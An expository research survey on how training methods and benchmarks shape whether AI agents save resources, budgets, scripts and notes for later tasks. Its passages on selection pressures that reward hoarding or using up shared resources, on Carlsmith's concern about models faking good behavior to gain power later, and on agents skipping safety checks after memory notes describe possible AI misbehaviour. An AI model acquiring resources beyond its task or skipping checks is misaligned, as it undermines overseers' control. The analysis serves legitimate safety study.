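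Krueger and colleagues then added an outer loop called population-based training, which trains several learners side by side. After a set number of steps, called the interval, it compares their rewards on the latest step and replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. It also makes random changes to their learning rates. The rewards and inner updates otherwise stayed the same, but many agents now learned to save. They tried populations of 10, 100 and 1,000 and found that saving required a large enough population and a short enough interval. Large populations are more likely to contain an unusually good saver for the outer loop to copy, and short intervals give the outer loop more chances to copy it before the inner updates train it to spend.

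A second test used ordinary prediction instead of rewards. The learner had to predict two random numbers, each averaging zero, so the best prediction for both was zero. But if it predicted more than 0.5 for one of them, the other was no longer random on the next step. Doing this added at least 0.25 to the average squared error on the current step but reduced the error on the next. Learners given standard training learned to predict zero, while those given population-based training often learned to accept the larger error now to make the next step easier.

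#### Selection over a longer period

One explanation is that the outer loop evaluates learners over a longer period than the inner updates do. An agent that saves on two consecutive steps earns 0 on the second, while one that spends on both earns $-1/2$ on the second. Selection based on the second step therefore favors the saver, even though every inner update discourages saving.

To test this explanation separately, Krueger and colleagues replaced population-based training with a second copy of REINFORCE as the outer loop, and trained it on the total reward over the last $T$ steps. Agents did not learn to save unless $T$ was greater than 1. When $T = 1$, the total contains only one step's reward, so it never includes the benefit of saving.

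#### Correlation between past and present actions

Population-based training could produce saving even with an interval of one step, which a longer period can't explain. The researchers suggest that the training picks up a correlation between saving now and already being in a better state, because an agent that saves now probably also saved last time.

Their example is a population of five agents that always save, each earning 0. One switches to spending, earns 1/2 from the savings it finds, and the outer loop copies it over another agent. On the next step, the copy finds savings and earns 1/2, but the original finds none and earns $-1/2$. If we continue under the same rules, both spenders earn $-1/2$ on the third step. The savers' 0 is then the best score, and copies of savers replace both spenders within a few more steps.

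Q-learning can exploit the same correlation without any outer loop. It estimates each action's value and usually takes the action with the higher estimate. In this experiment, each estimate was the average reward that had followed the action so far, and the agent chose at random 10% of the time. The agent ended up mostly saving in 10 of 30 runs, and in the runs that the main text shows in detail, it saved about 80 to 90% of the time. Mostly-saving agents still appeared when the researchers ran the experiment for 50,000 steps instead of 3,000.

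These results needed a special initialization, because without something like it every agent learned to spend. Each agent began with an invented memory of spending after it had already spent, with a reward of $-1/2$, and its first episode started as if it had just saved.

The agent acts in streaks, so saving mostly follows saving and earns 0. If good and bad starts were equally common whichever action the agent took, saving would instead average $-1/2$ and spending 0. An occasional random choice to spend earns 1/2, which raises the estimate for spending. Once it overtakes the estimate for saving, the agent spends several times in a row, earns $-1/2$ each time after the first, and the estimate falls again. In the mostly-saving runs, both estimates hovered around $-0.07$. In the other runs, the estimates settled near $-0.45$ for spending and $-0.92$ for saving.

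*Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, by Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, contains a theoretical result suggesting that agents of the first kind never settle. It shows that such learners can converge only to a policy whose actions are all optimal given that policy. Spending always earns 1/2 more in the present episode, so only an agent that always spends would meet this condition. The result doesn't apply here exactly, because it is for environments that respond to the policy itself rather than to the previous action. But it is consistent with the two nearly equal estimates, which keep the agent switching between actions.

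### Moving learners between environments

Krueger and colleagues also tested a countermeasure they call context swapping. They gave several learners separate copies of the environment and moved each learner to a different copy at every step. A learner that saves then leaves the benefit for whichever learner arrives next, so learners that save are no longer more likely to find savings.

In both tests, context swapping brought saving close to the level seen without an outer loop, except in small populations with short intervals. With 10 learners and an interval of one step, agents still saved up to 20% of the time. None of the Q-learning agents saved most of the time once context swapping was used.

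It failed in a more elaborate simulation of a news recommender, with ten types of reader and ten types of article. Showing readers an article made them more interested in that type, and readers who liked what they saw came back more often. The recommender was a small neural network trained to predict the next click, with no reward for changing the readership. Krueger and colleagues compared 20 learners with and without population-based training, which copied the most accurate learners every 10 steps, and repeated the comparison 20 times.

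With population-based training, the recommenders became accurate sooner, but the mix of readers and their interests also changed faster, and interests changed more overall. Some change is inevitable in the simulation, and the readership usually narrowed to a single type within a few hundred steps, so we need to compare recommenders of equal accuracy. The readership changed less under population-based training than under ordinary training when accuracy was below about 60%, but more when it was above that. The more accurate recommenders therefore seem to have gained some of their accuracy by changing their readers. This pattern held as long as the initial mix of readers was roughly even and the mix changed faster than individual interests.

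Context swapping had no significant effect on the speed or amount of change in this simulation, and without population-based training it mainly made learning harder. The researchers think it doesn't work well here because the simulation's copies drift apart. A recommender trained to serve one readership may do badly when moved to another. The same could happen with coding agents if each works on a codebase that its earlier changes have shaped.

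### Weaker outer loops

Developers run outer loops of their own, though they may not think of them that way. During training they save copies of the model, called checkpoints, then test them and keep the best. They also compare finished models to choose learning rates and other settings.

Whether choosing between checkpoints can favor saving depends on how developers test them. If every checkpoint gets a clean machine and isolated tasks, nothing it saves can affect its result. If each checkpoint works for a week using its own account and developers compare performance on the last day, those that saved early have an advantage. Carlsmith describes a similar case in which 1,000 agents each play 100 games of StarCraft, and the developers keep the one that does best in the final game. An agent that could sacrifice earlier games to do better in the last one would have some advantage.

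Selecting a checkpoint once probably has a small effect. Suppose eight checkpoints differ in how often they save, with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, and that saving has a correlation of 0.2 with the test score. The best of eight normally distributed scores is on average 1.42 standard deviations above the mean, so choosing the top scorer raises the rate of saving by about $1.42 \times 0.2 \times 5 = 1.4$ percentage points. If saving reduces reward within each episode, further training could easily undo that. But if developers built each new model on the previous top scorer and nothing undid the gains, ten rounds would add about 14 points.

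Carlsmith mentions an even looser form of selection, sometimes called "grad student descent", in which researchers try many algorithms and keep the ones that work best. Carlsmith expects this to be so much weaker than gradient descent that it can be ignored when estimating how likely training is to produce a model that fakes good behavior to gain power later. Krueger and colleagues' results give some support to this view in the case of saving. Choosing one checkpoint at the end of a run resembles population-based training with a small population and a very long interval, and their agents were least likely to save under those conditions.

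### Attempts that share one environment

GRPO, the method used in Amazon's runs, scores each attempt at a task against the average of its group. Trainers usually give every attempt its own sandbox, but attempts might still share an outside resource, such as a limited number of calls to a paid service. Training could then favor attempts that use up the shared calls, because leaving fewer for the others can lower the group's average.

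If $n$ attempts share a resource and attempt $i$ earns $r_i$, its distance from the group average is

$$A_i = r_i - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j} r_j = \frac{n-1}{n}\,\big(r_i - \bar r_{-i}\big)$$

where $\bar r_{-i}$ is the average reward of the other attempts. Suppose an action costs attempt $i$ an amount $c$ and raises the reward of each other attempt by $b$. It then changes $A_i$ by

$$-\frac{n-1}{n}\,(c + b)$$

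When an attempt helps the others in its group, its score relative to the group falls, just as it would if its own reward had dropped. For example, suppose one of eight attempts leaves some calls unused without reducing its own chance of passing, and each of the others becomes 10 percentage points more likely to pass. Together the others gain 0.7 in expected reward, but the first attempt's score relative to the group falls by 0.0875, so the update makes leaving calls for others less likely.

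Using up calls that the others need has the opposite effect. If an attempt makes each of the others 10 percentage points less likely to pass, its relative score rises by 0.0875, even though its own reward doesn't change. If the extra calls also reduced its own expected reward by 0.05, its relative score would still rise by about 0.044. In general, the update favors taking calls from the others whenever this reduces each of their expected rewards by more than it reduces the attempt's own.

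An attempt can also help the whole group, for example by building a cache of search results that benefits all eight attempts equally. The benefit cancels when the attempts are compared, and the only difference left is the resources that attempt used to build the cache.

GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, which changes the size of these effects but can't reverse them if the action changes all the other attempts' scores by the same amount. A fixed baseline would remove the penalty for helping other attempts and the reward for harming them, since the update would then reflect only how much the action lowers the attempt's own score. The update also ignores effects on attempts at other tasks, because they belong to different groups. Leaving resources for a different task therefore earns no credit and is penalized only for lowering the attempt's own score.

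Krueger and colleagues explain context swapping similarly. The next learner benefits from what the saver left, so the saver ranks lower relative to other learners when the outer loop chooses which to copy. Their experiments didn't use GRPO or let several attempts draw on one resource at the same time. For language-model agents, this pressure against saving is therefore a prediction from the formula, and its size would depend on how much the attempts share.

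### When resets are incomplete

An environment can also carry state between episodes by accident. In *How to Stop Shipping Low-Quality RL Environments (with Examples)*, Auriel W, who has worked on reinforcement learning for Google's Gemini models, lists incomplete resets among the common faults in training environments. State left over from one episode can affect the next, so training may credit or blame the model for something that happened earlier. Auriel W recommends fixing the environment first if it causes more than 5% of episodes to fail, but gives no figure for how often incomplete resets cause such failures. The checks Amazon runs before reusing a grading machine also suggest leftover state is a practical concern, but they don't show how common it is.

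We can adapt the saving test to see what an occasional failure would change. Suppose savings survive into the next episode with probability $f$, and that otherwise the episode starts as if the agent had spent. The average reward becomes

$$f q - \frac{q}{2} - \frac{1}{2}$$

Saving now increases total reward in the long run only if $f$ is greater than 1/2, so it doesn't help if resets fail 5% of the time. The threshold is lower when saving takes less away from the current reward. If copying a script reduces the current reward by 0.005 and the script would add 0.2 to the next reward if it survives, copying increases total reward as long as more than 2.5% of resets fail.

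Ordinary per-episode updates would still not teach the agent to leave a script for later episodes. The script helps a later episode, but the updates don't credit that gain to the episode that saved it. The gain is only random variation in the later episode's starting conditions, which averages out. The updates can teach the agent to look for saved scripts, because finding a working one in the shared folder raises the score in the same episode. An agent trained with incomplete resets might therefore become good at using what earlier episodes left without learning to leave anything itself.

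Some training setups would close this gap by treating the end of a task as an interruption and adding a critic's estimate of future reward. A persistent environment then gives the critic real data about what leftover resources are worth. If the critic's input includes the credit balance, it can learn that episodes starting with more credits tend to score higher, and the update can then reinforce leaving credits unspent.

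### Learning whether state lasts

To save usefully, an agent needs to know what will still be there later. May, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Agents Across Runtime Contracts*, tested whether models learn this from examples. Their agents solve tasks by writing short Python programs, one per turn. A persistent interpreter keeps variables between turns, while a stateless one clears them, although progress on the task remains.

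In the main task, an agent must inspect items to discover their hidden properties, then choose a valuable set within a weight limit. The researchers collected 1,000 pairs of worked examples, with the same problem solved once in each kind of interpreter. They trained one copy of the 8-billion-parameter model Qwen3-8B on the examples from each interpreter, then ran both copies in both interpreters on 25 new problems. They also varied how many tool calls the agent could make in a single turn. The scores below are shares of the best possible value.

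| Trained on | Deployed in | Up to 80 calls per turn | Up to 25 calls per turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persistent | Persistent | 0.77 | 0.66 |
| Persistent | Stateless | 0.61 | 0.07 |
| Stateless | Stateless | 0.51 | 0.26 |
| Stateless | Persistent | 0.23 | 0.12 |

The agent trained on persistent examples kept relying on variables after the interpreter stopped preserving them. With 80 calls per turn, it could usually rebuild its records within one turn, but it used 4.4 times as many tokens as it did in the persistent interpreter. With 25 calls, it often hit the limit before it finished rebuilding, the reset erased the partial records, and it had to start again. It made 681 inspections per problem on average but covered only about 26 different items.

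The stateless-trained agent also did worse in the unfamiliar persistent interpreter, even though that interpreter kept everything the stateless one did and more. The agent's training examples had never shown it how to keep state.

The prompts also told each agent which kind of interpreter it was using, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of persistent variables. The stateless examples were about 2.3 times as long, and 117 of the 1,000 showed signs of being cut short. The researchers found the same kind of collapse when they retrained the persistent agent from two other base models, Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. But in two other types of task, tightening the limit didn't cause a comparable collapse specific to the mismatch.

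These agents learned by imitating worked examples, without any reward for saving. They kept things only for later steps of the same task, so the study doesn't show that an agent will save for a different task. But it suggests a related risk, because an agent can form an assumption during training about what will last and still act on it in deployment, where it may be false. If training machines are always wiped between tasks, an agent might similarly treat a machine as disposable even when it isn't wiped, though May and colleagues didn't test this.

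Giving the agent storage may not be enough to correct the assumption. In a follow-up, May and colleagues preserved variables for the next turn whenever the limit had interrupted the agent. This recovered only about 17% of the lost quality. When they also told the agent which variables had been preserved, it started over after 31% of interruptions instead of 86%, but its final scores didn't improve.

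## Training on sequences of tasks that share one budget

Developers can reward saving without a persistent environment. They put several tasks in one episode, let files and credits carry over from each task to the next, add up the scores, and reset everything only when the episode ends. If an episode contains $n$ tasks and task $j$ earns $R_j$, an action taken during task $i$ has the return

$$G = R_i + R_{i+1} + \dots + R_n$$

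As in the earlier batch of support tickets, the coding agent then gets credit for copying its diagnostic script if the script raises later scores. Suppose copying still lowers the current reward by 0.005 but makes the agent 10 percentage points more likely to pass the next task. With both tasks in one episode, training changes the probability of copying, on average, in proportion to $+0.095$ instead of $-0.005$. Saving a script becomes an ordinary skill that raises reward some steps later, like reading the error log before editing the code.

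The longer return is also noisier, because it includes the agent's luck on every later task. Suppose the agent passes 3/8 of its tasks and copies the script half the time. After about 200 two-task episodes, the typical chance difference in average return between attempts with and without copying would shrink to 0.095, the size of the benefit. If episodes had ten tasks and the script still helped with only one, this would take about 1,000 episodes.

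### The last task

In the earlier credit example, an agent with $b$ credits and $n$ tasks left, including the current one, should spend $b/n$ on the current task. If it starts with 12 credits and three tasks, it should have 8 credits left after the first task, 4 after the second, and 0 after the third. The shadow price of a leftover credit is 2.5 after each of the first two tasks and zero after the third, so an agent that knows which task is last should save nothing from it.

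The agent may know which task is last because the prompt gives the number of tasks. It may also have learned to count tasks, if every training episode had three. An agent that counts would spend its last credits on a user's third request and have none left for a fourth.

### When the number of tasks is uncertain

Now suppose that after each task another one follows with probability $p$. The most reward the agent can expect from $b$ credits satisfies

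$$V(b) = \max_x \big\{10\sqrt{x} + p\,V(b-x)\big\}$$

and the solution is to spend a share $1-p^2$ of whatever is left and keep the rest. At $p = 0.9$, the agent divides its 12 credits just as the earlier critic with a discount of 0.9 taught it to, keeping 9.7 after the first task. But now later tasks can really follow, so it expects a total reward of 79.5, compared with 34.6 if it spends everything at once.

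This reserve shrinks but never reaches zero, because another task might always follow. When the sequence ends, about 3.6 credits are left over on average. The agent was right to keep them given what it knew, even though they look like waste afterwards.

The best reserve also depends on what the agent can infer from each new task about how many will follow. If half of all users bring one task and the other half bring ten, the agent should spend 3.7 credits on the first. If a second task arrives, the agent can infer that eight more will follow, and it should spend about 0.9 credits on each of the nine remaining tasks. To teach a reserve that suits real users, developers would need training sequences whose lengths resemble real ones. If training never goes past ten tasks, the agent can learn to spend all its remaining credits on the tenth.

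### Prices and caps across episodes

Formal work on budgets that span many episodes takes another approach, which keeps each episode separate and changes its objective. The running price that Lee and colleagues use is a deduction from the episode's reward for each unit consumed. After each episode, their method updates this price, $\lambda$:

$$\lambda_{\text{next}} = \max\{0,\ \lambda - \eta\,(\text{allowance} - \text{consumption})\}$$

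The allowance is an equal share of the total budget, and $\eta$ sets the size of the adjustment. With an allowance of 4 credits and a price of 2, our agent spends 6.25 on a task. If $\eta$ is 0.2, the price rises to 2.45, and the agent spends about 4.2 on the next task.

Lee and colleagues prove that the total shortfall from the best possible plan grows roughly with the square root of the number of episodes, so the average shortfall per episode shrinks as the number of episodes grows. Although that number is known in advance, the price responds only to past consumption, so it doesn't drop to zero for the last episode as an exact plan would require. This matters little over a long series.

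Brantley, Dudík and colleagues (2020), in *Constrained episodic reinforcement learning in concave-convex and knapsack settings*, cap resource consumption instead of penalizing it. They plan each episode so that its expected consumption stays slightly below an equal share of the total budget. This margin reduces the risk of exceeding the budget by chance.

In both methods, the planning across episodes happens in the rule that sets the price or the cap. An agent trained on isolated tasks with such a price would be frugal, but it wouldn't respond to the number of tasks ahead unless it could see the price change.

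### AllocBench

Wang and Xu built AllocBench (July 2026) to test whether language models save a limited budget for later tasks when that is worthwhile. Each of its 24 test streams contains 60 problems of eight hidden types, and the model can build at most three tools. A tool earns one point for the current problem and one for every later problem of the same type. A problem the model skips earns nothing.

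Three of the types are common and together make up 85% of draws. Each common type appears about 13 to 23 times in a stream, while each of the five rare types appears 1 to 6 times. Every stream has a rare type among its first three problems, so a model that immediately builds tools wastes at least one of its three slots. Wang and Xu told the models how many problems and types to expect, but not how common each type was.

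The same streams appear in four framings. In the most abstract, the problems are colored balls and the model writes KEEP or PASS. In the second, the model sees numeric problems with varying cover stories, such as finding the last person left in a counting-out circle, and claims or skips each type without writing code. The third requires Python code with every claim, but the code's correctness doesn't affect the score. In the full version, the model writes scripts, which the benchmark tests and reruns on later problems.

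Wang and Xu's main measure is first-sight commitment, the share of a model's tools that it builds the first time it sees a type.

| Model | Colored balls | Numeric, no code | Code required | Full script writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 28% | 33% | 99% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 4% | 0% | 92% | 99% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 15% | 29% | 85% | 88% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 24% | 0% | 39% | 100% |

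All four models usually waited for a color to repeat, but they almost never waited when they had to write working scripts. Early in one stream of balls, Opus wrote that it was "still gathering information", but on the first problem of the corresponding script-writing stream, it announced a script for that type of problem. Two of the figures for GPT-5.4-mini are based on few decisions, because it claimed nothing in 17 of the 24 numeric streams without code and wrote no script in 13 of the full ones.

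Waiting for a type's second appearance before building a tool is better because passing over a common type once loses one point, while building a tool for a rare type uses up a slot that could have earned about 15. On streams like those in the test, building at the second appearance earns 43.0 points on average, compared with 34.6 at the first.

But the models didn't know the streams had this structure. If all mixtures of frequencies are equally likely, building at the second appearance scores 37.0 points in Wang and Xu's simulations, compared with 36.7 at the first and 35.5 at the third. So a model that built immediately gave up very little, given what it knew. The same models waited when the items in the same sequences were balls, which is stronger evidence of a problem.

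Wang and Xu repeated two of the framings with Haiku and charged up to 24 points per tool. At 24 points, almost no tool could earn back its charge, which makes the difference between the framings harder to justify. In the ball game, how often Haiku built a tool when it met a new type fell from 14–35% to 1–6%, depending on how many tools it could build. When it had to supply code, the rate stayed between 85% and 100%. Even in the ball game, Haiku eventually built tools that weren't worth the charge. With three slots and a charge of 24 points, it lost 33.4 points per stream, while it would have lost none by building nothing.

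The last-task effect applies here too. An unused slot has no use after the 60th problem, so a model near the end of a stream should build a tool even for a problem type it is seeing for the first time. First-sight commitment counts this sensible choice as eagerness, so it can't show whether a model uses up its reserve at the right time.

### Training a model to wait

Wang and Xu then trained an open model, Qwen2.5-Coder-14B-Instruct, on the ball game. Unlike the commercial models, it started out eager in every framing. Training lasted 20 steps, with 25 new streams per step and four attempts at each stream. It used PPO, a policy gradient method with a critic. Each decision received credit for all the points that followed in the stream, without discounting, so the credit for leaving a slot open included any points gained from it later in the episode.

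First-sight commitment in the ball game fell from 74% to 6%. The share of types the model kept when it first saw them fell from 58% to 3%, but it still kept about 60% when they appeared a second time, so it hadn't simply become reluctant to build. The habit carried over to versions in which Wang and Xu replaced the balls with coins, arrows or potions, but not to numeric problems. The scores below are percentages of the points that a planner with perfect hindsight could have earned.

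| Framing | First-sight, before | First-sight, after | Score, before | Score, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored balls | 74% | 6% | 74.8% | 79.6% |
| Reworded games | 65% | 3% | – | – |
| Numeric, no code | 62% | 69% | 49.2% | 34.8% |
| Code required | 76% | 67% | 61.2% | 41.7% |
| Full script writing | 91% | 95% | – | – |

The gain in the ball game's score could be due to chance, so the model's timing changed much more than its results. It may have learned to wait too long, since after training it typically built at the second or third appearance. In a separate run, Wang and Xu didn't tell the model during training how many types there were. First-sight commitment fell only to 35%, but the model collected just as many points. The score with code required dropped sharply mostly because the trained model gave no valid decision on 73% of its turns, up from 46%, and the benchmark counted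 each of those as a pass.

During training, the critic also saw how common each type really was, which is information a developer might not be able to provide. The model never saw it, but the critic's access made it easier to tell a good decision from a lucky one. Wang and Xu contrast this successful run with four pilots that used GRPO and a single score for the whole stream. In that setup, a tool for a rare type gets the same credit as a tool for a common one if the model built both in the same stream. The experiment shows that a model can quickly learn to reserve a budget when the reward favors it, but not that ordinary training would be enough.

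### Whether single-task training explains the gap

Wang and Xu conjecture that the commercial models build scripts too eagerly because of how developers train them to code. Coding datasets consist of unrelated problems with independent rewards, so a tool built for one has no expected value for the next. Many developers also penalize long answers. Wang and Xu argue that such training provides no gradient toward saving budget for later tasks, and that a request for code then triggers the models' habit of solving whatever problem is in front of them.

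The derivation for isolated tasks supports the claim that the gradient doesn't push toward saving. But these models already have some skill at budgeting, perhaps from human text, and the lack of a push wouldn't remove it. Something has to override that skill, and isolated training could do so in a way the conjecture doesn't spell out. An agent that declines its only task scores zero, while an agent that attempts it sometimes passes, so training steadily favors attempting whatever appears. This habit could work against saving in AllocBench, where waiting means leaving a problem unsolved.

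That pressure would have to be tied to writing code, because Opus and GPT-5.6 Sol never claimed a numeric problem at first sight when no code was involved. This result also makes it unlikely that the models fail to notice when two problems have the same type. In the full version, they tried to run a script on the wrong type in only 4.6% of cases, though this figure doesn't count the times they failed to reuse a script that would have worked.

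Less chance to reason before acting could explain part of the gap. The prompt for the ball game asked for a sentence or two of thought before each decision. The GPT models ran with reasoning switched off in every framing, because the interface Wang and Xu used didn't allow tools with reasoning on, and GPT-5.6 Sol produced no visible deliberation while writing scripts. It may therefore have had less chance to consider waiting than it had in the ball game. But the Claude models wrote out some reasoning in every framing and still wrote scripts just as readily.

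The habit could also predate reinforcement learning. In human text, people often answer programming questions by writing a program, and rarely decline to because a more common question might come later. AllocBench can't distinguish this explanation from the conjecture, since developers haven't published their full training methods and Wang and Xu didn't compare models before and after training on code.

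The Qwen experiment doesn't settle the matter either. The model's learned habit failed as soon as numeric problems appeared, before it had to write any code, so a reflex triggered by code can't explain the failure. A simpler explanation is that training on 500 streams of a single game taught the model something specific to games of that kind.

A direct test would train two copies of a model on the same coding problems, one copy on each problem separately and the other on streams of problems that share a tool budget. If the conjecture is right, only the first copy should become more likely to build. Until someone runs that test, the conjecture is a reasonable guess that fits most of the results. AllocBench's tasks are also synthetic. Real requests don't fall into eight types with fixed frequencies, and a script often needs changes before anyone can reuse it.

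### Six problems on one budget

In AllocBench, models have to save for problems they haven't seen. *R^3-Bench* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, August 2026) is an easier test, in which the model sees six problems at once and has to divide one budget among them. The problems come from olympiad mathematics, competitive programming and abstract reasoning, with 50 sets of six in each domain. The budget is either 20% or 80% of what the same model uses when it has no limit. It is measured in output tokens when the model has no tools, and in actions, such as running a program, when it does.

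To measure how much a model loses by dividing its budget poorly, Wang and colleagues also ran it on every problem separately at several budget levels, five times each. They then calculated which division of the shared budget would have produced the most correct answers. This "oracle" beat the model's own performance in 71 of the 72 combinations of model, domain, budget and tool access, and matched it in the other. The table shows the average number of problems solved, out of six, in competitive programming with tools.

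| Model | Own division, 20% budget | Oracle, 20% budget | Own division, 80% budget | Oracle, 80% budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 2.60 | 4.90 | 4.10 | 5.53 |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 2.78 | 2.96 | 4.72 | 5.46 |
| GLM-5.2 | 2.02 | 3.90 | 4.06 | 5.06 |
| Hy-3 | 1.00 | 3.00 | 1.38 | 3.56 |
| GPT-5.5 | 1.92 | 2.00 | 4.80 | 5.53 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2.24 | 3.56 | 4.52 | 5.08 |

The oracle has an unfair advantage because it chooses with hindsight from success rates based on five runs, so it will sometimes pick a budget level at which the model was merely lucky. Some of the token budgets were also too small to reveal much about planning. GPT-5.5, which ran with its thinking turned off, had 36 tokens for six abstract reasoning problems at the tighter setting. But dividing the budget equally would also have beaten at least three of the six models at the looser setting without tools, counting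 a problem as solved if any separate run solved it within its equal share.

Without tools, every model was less accurate on the sixth problem than on the first at both budget levels, even though the order was random. With the tighter budget, the first problem took between 20.5% and 52.9% of the output, compared with an equal share of 16.7%. The models also ran out of budget more often toward the end. We'd expect this from an agent that undervalues the budget it leaves for later problems.

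Some models made the opposite mistake and used too little of the budget on some problems. With tools and the looser budget, four of the six models missed problems that the oracle would have solved most often because they stopped after partial progress. An agent can be bad at budgeting without consistently using too much or too little. R^3-Bench doesn't vary how the models were trained, so it can't show whether training on isolated tasks caused either mistake.

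Wang and colleagues required three of the models to try every problem once before using a second action on any. In programming, this rule raised the number of problems solved from 2.60 to 4.10 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, from 2.02 to 2.92 for GLM-5.2 and from 1.00 to 1.56 for Hy-3. In mathematics and abstract reasoning, it sometimes lowered scores. Wang and colleagues think early attempts are most useful when the feedback, such as a failed test, shows where more effort would help. They suggest training models to make these decisions themselves, but haven't tried it.

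### Rewards for staying within a budget

In *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (October 2026), Lamb, Golinski and colleagues trained models to manage a budget, but each budget covered only one task. Every training episode paired a task with a randomly chosen limit on tokens, calls to other software or turns, and the agent saw the total and remaining budget at every turn. The researchers trained Qwen3.5 models with 4 and 9 billion parameters, mostly on AppWorld, a set of simulated apps that an agent operates by writing Python.

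Showing the agent its budget did not reliably keep it within the limit. With a limit of 36 turns, the untrained 9-billion-parameter model completed only 37% of tasks within budget. Training on task success alone raised this share, but the agent used roughly the same amount regardless of the limit. Agents trained with rewards that depended on the budget generally used more turns and tokens when they had more available. They also learned to combine several calls in one turn, and did so more when turns were scarce. The stronger versions still worked with limits they hadn't seen in training and on a separate set of personal-assistant tasks.

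One of the simplest rewards, which gives full credit for success within the budget and nothing for going over, did almost as well as the best. Its success rate was on average 3.3 percentage points below that of the best method at each budget. The smallest average gap was 2.9 points, for a reward that subtracts two penalties: one for how far the agent goes over budget, and another that rises if it goes over too often at that budget. Most of these comparisons use a single training run per method, so the exact ranking could change.

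None of this gives the agent a reason to save for another request. Under the simple reward, the agent earns the same whether it finishes with 20 turns left or one. A reward that penalizes every turn from the start would lead it to leave more turns unused, but only because the penalty makes it frugal. To train the agent to save, developers could let unused turns carry over to another task in the same episode and add the two tasks' scores together. The agent already sees its remaining budget at every turn, and that budget would then cover both tasks.

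## Memory that links separate tasks

When several tasks share one episode, the agent can see what resources it has left. But real users' requests often arrive in separate sessions, each with a fresh context. If the coding agent reserves a spare machine on Monday, the machine may still be running on Thursday, but the agent won't know unless something in the new session reveals it.

Memory can help an agent save resources in two ways. First, notes, scripts and lessons are themselves resources worth keeping. *A Survey of Agent Memory in the Second Half* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes long-term memory as the place where agents turn experience into reusable knowledge and skills. Second, memory lets an agent use other things it saved. For example, a later session can use a spare machine if a note gives the machine's name and login. Some resources need no note, such as a credit balance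 that the agent can look up.

### One note across two requests

Suppose the agent repairs the export on Monday and writes in its memory store that the diagnostic script is in the shared folder. The session ends with a score of $R_1$. On Thursday a similar export breaks. A new session opens the store, reads the note, runs the script and earns $R_2$. Training that scores each request separately would adjust these two choices by

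$$R_1\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(\text{write} \mid \text{Monday}) \;+\; R_2\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(\text{read} \mid \text{Thursday})$$

The note's benefit is part of $R_2$, which multiplies only the term for the decision to read. To reinforce writing because it helped, the trainer would have to replace $R_1$ in the first term with something like $R_1 + \gamma R_2$, so that Thursday's score counted toward Monday's decision to write. Ordinary training can teach reading because its benefit comes in the same session. Similarly, incomplete resets can teach an agent to look for scripts but can't teach it to leave them.

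A note's value also depends on whether the agent later uses it. *Memory Matters, but Retrieval Is Not Enough* (2026) says that the agent must write the information, retrieve it when needed and apply it. If following a note would raise the chance of success by 20 percentage points, but the agent opens it half the time and follows it in half of those cases, writing the note raises that chance by only 5 points. An agent that seldom uses its notes has little to gain from learning to write them, even if training credits earlier sessions for later results.

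### Giving memory to an agent trained without it

An agent that has practised only isolated tasks can still keep notes if developers give it a memory store and tell it to, because it has seen many notes written by people. But it was never trained on whether its own notes helped with a later task, so it may write too little or record things that don't help.

Studies of agents with memory have found problems of this kind, though they don't show that single-task training is the cause. In *Persistent Memory and Iterative Improvement in an LLM Agent for Chinese-Character Drawing* (2026), free-form notes raised first-attempt success by 4.6 percentage points, a modest gain given how much the notes grew. In *Delivered, Not Used* (2026), coding agents solved about 17 to 20 tasks only with memory and about 15 to 21 only without it. Two sets of runs without memory also differed by about 18 tasks in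 each direction, so memory had no clear overall effect.

Agents also overstate things in their notes. *Remembered as Brief* (2026) found that assistants stored a user's passing remark as a trait in 78 to 100% of cases, depending on the model. In *The Memory Trap* (2026), agents wrote notes after low-stakes jobs, such as deleting an outdated to-do file, then faced high-stakes tasks that called for a check before acting. For two Claude models, the notes had a larger effect on how often the agent skipped the check than raw transcripts of the same jobs did.

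Even accurate lessons can become outdated. In *Experience Rot* (2026), agents succeeded only 46% of the time when their own experience from an earlier task was out of date. When the researchers instead gave them a hand-written history that included checking the result, the agents copied that step and succeeded 88% of the time.

### Repeated attempts at one task

Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents*, built a training method, LaMer, in which later scores do reach back. The agent gets up to three attempts at a task. After a failed attempt it writes a reflection, which it can read during the next one. An action at step $t$ of attempt $n$ has the return

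$$\big(r_{n,t} + \gamma_{\text{step}}\,r_{n,t+1} + \gamma_{\text{step}}^2\,r_{n,t+2} + \dots\big) \;+\; \big(\gamma_{\text{traj}}\,W_{n+1} + \gamma_{\text{traj}}^2\,W_{n+2} + \dots\big)$$

where $r_{n,t}$ is the reward at that step and $W_m$ is the discounted reward of the whole of attempt $m$. The first bracket runs to the end of the current attempt and the second to the last attempt. The first discount, $\gamma_{\text{step}}$, applies within an attempt, and the second, $\gamma_{\text{traj}}$, applies between attempts. Jiang and colleagues call each attempt an episode, but the incentivized episode is all three.

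The second discount, $\gamma_{\text{traj}}$, determines whether exploring is worthwhile. Suppose that going straight for the goal succeeds 30% of the time on each attempt. Using the first attempt to explore makes that attempt fail, but raises the success rate of each later one to 80%. Success gives a reward of 1 and ends the trial. With $\gamma_{\text{traj}} = 0.6$, the average discounted reward is 0.54 for exploring and 0.48 for going straight. If $\gamma_{\text{traj}}$ is below about 0.5, going straight is better. Training on single attempts would discourage exploring, because the average reward for one attempt is 0 for exploring and 0.30 for going straight.

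The experiments used the 4-billion-parameter model Qwen3-4B and a cross-attempt discount of 0.6. Sokoban is a box-pushing puzzle, MineSweeper requires the agent to work out where mines are hidden, and Webshop is a simulated online shop. The table compares LaMer with GiGPO, a relative of GRPO and the strongest of the ordinary training methods. Both methods used the same number of attempts per update.

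| Task | Ordinary training, first attempt | LaMer, first attempt | Ordinary training, within three | LaMer, within three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban | 41.6% | 42.4% | 44.1% | 55.9% |
| MineSweeper | 52.0% | 44.1% | 55.1% | 74.4% |
| Webshop | 73.4% | 67.8% | 75.2% | 89.1% |

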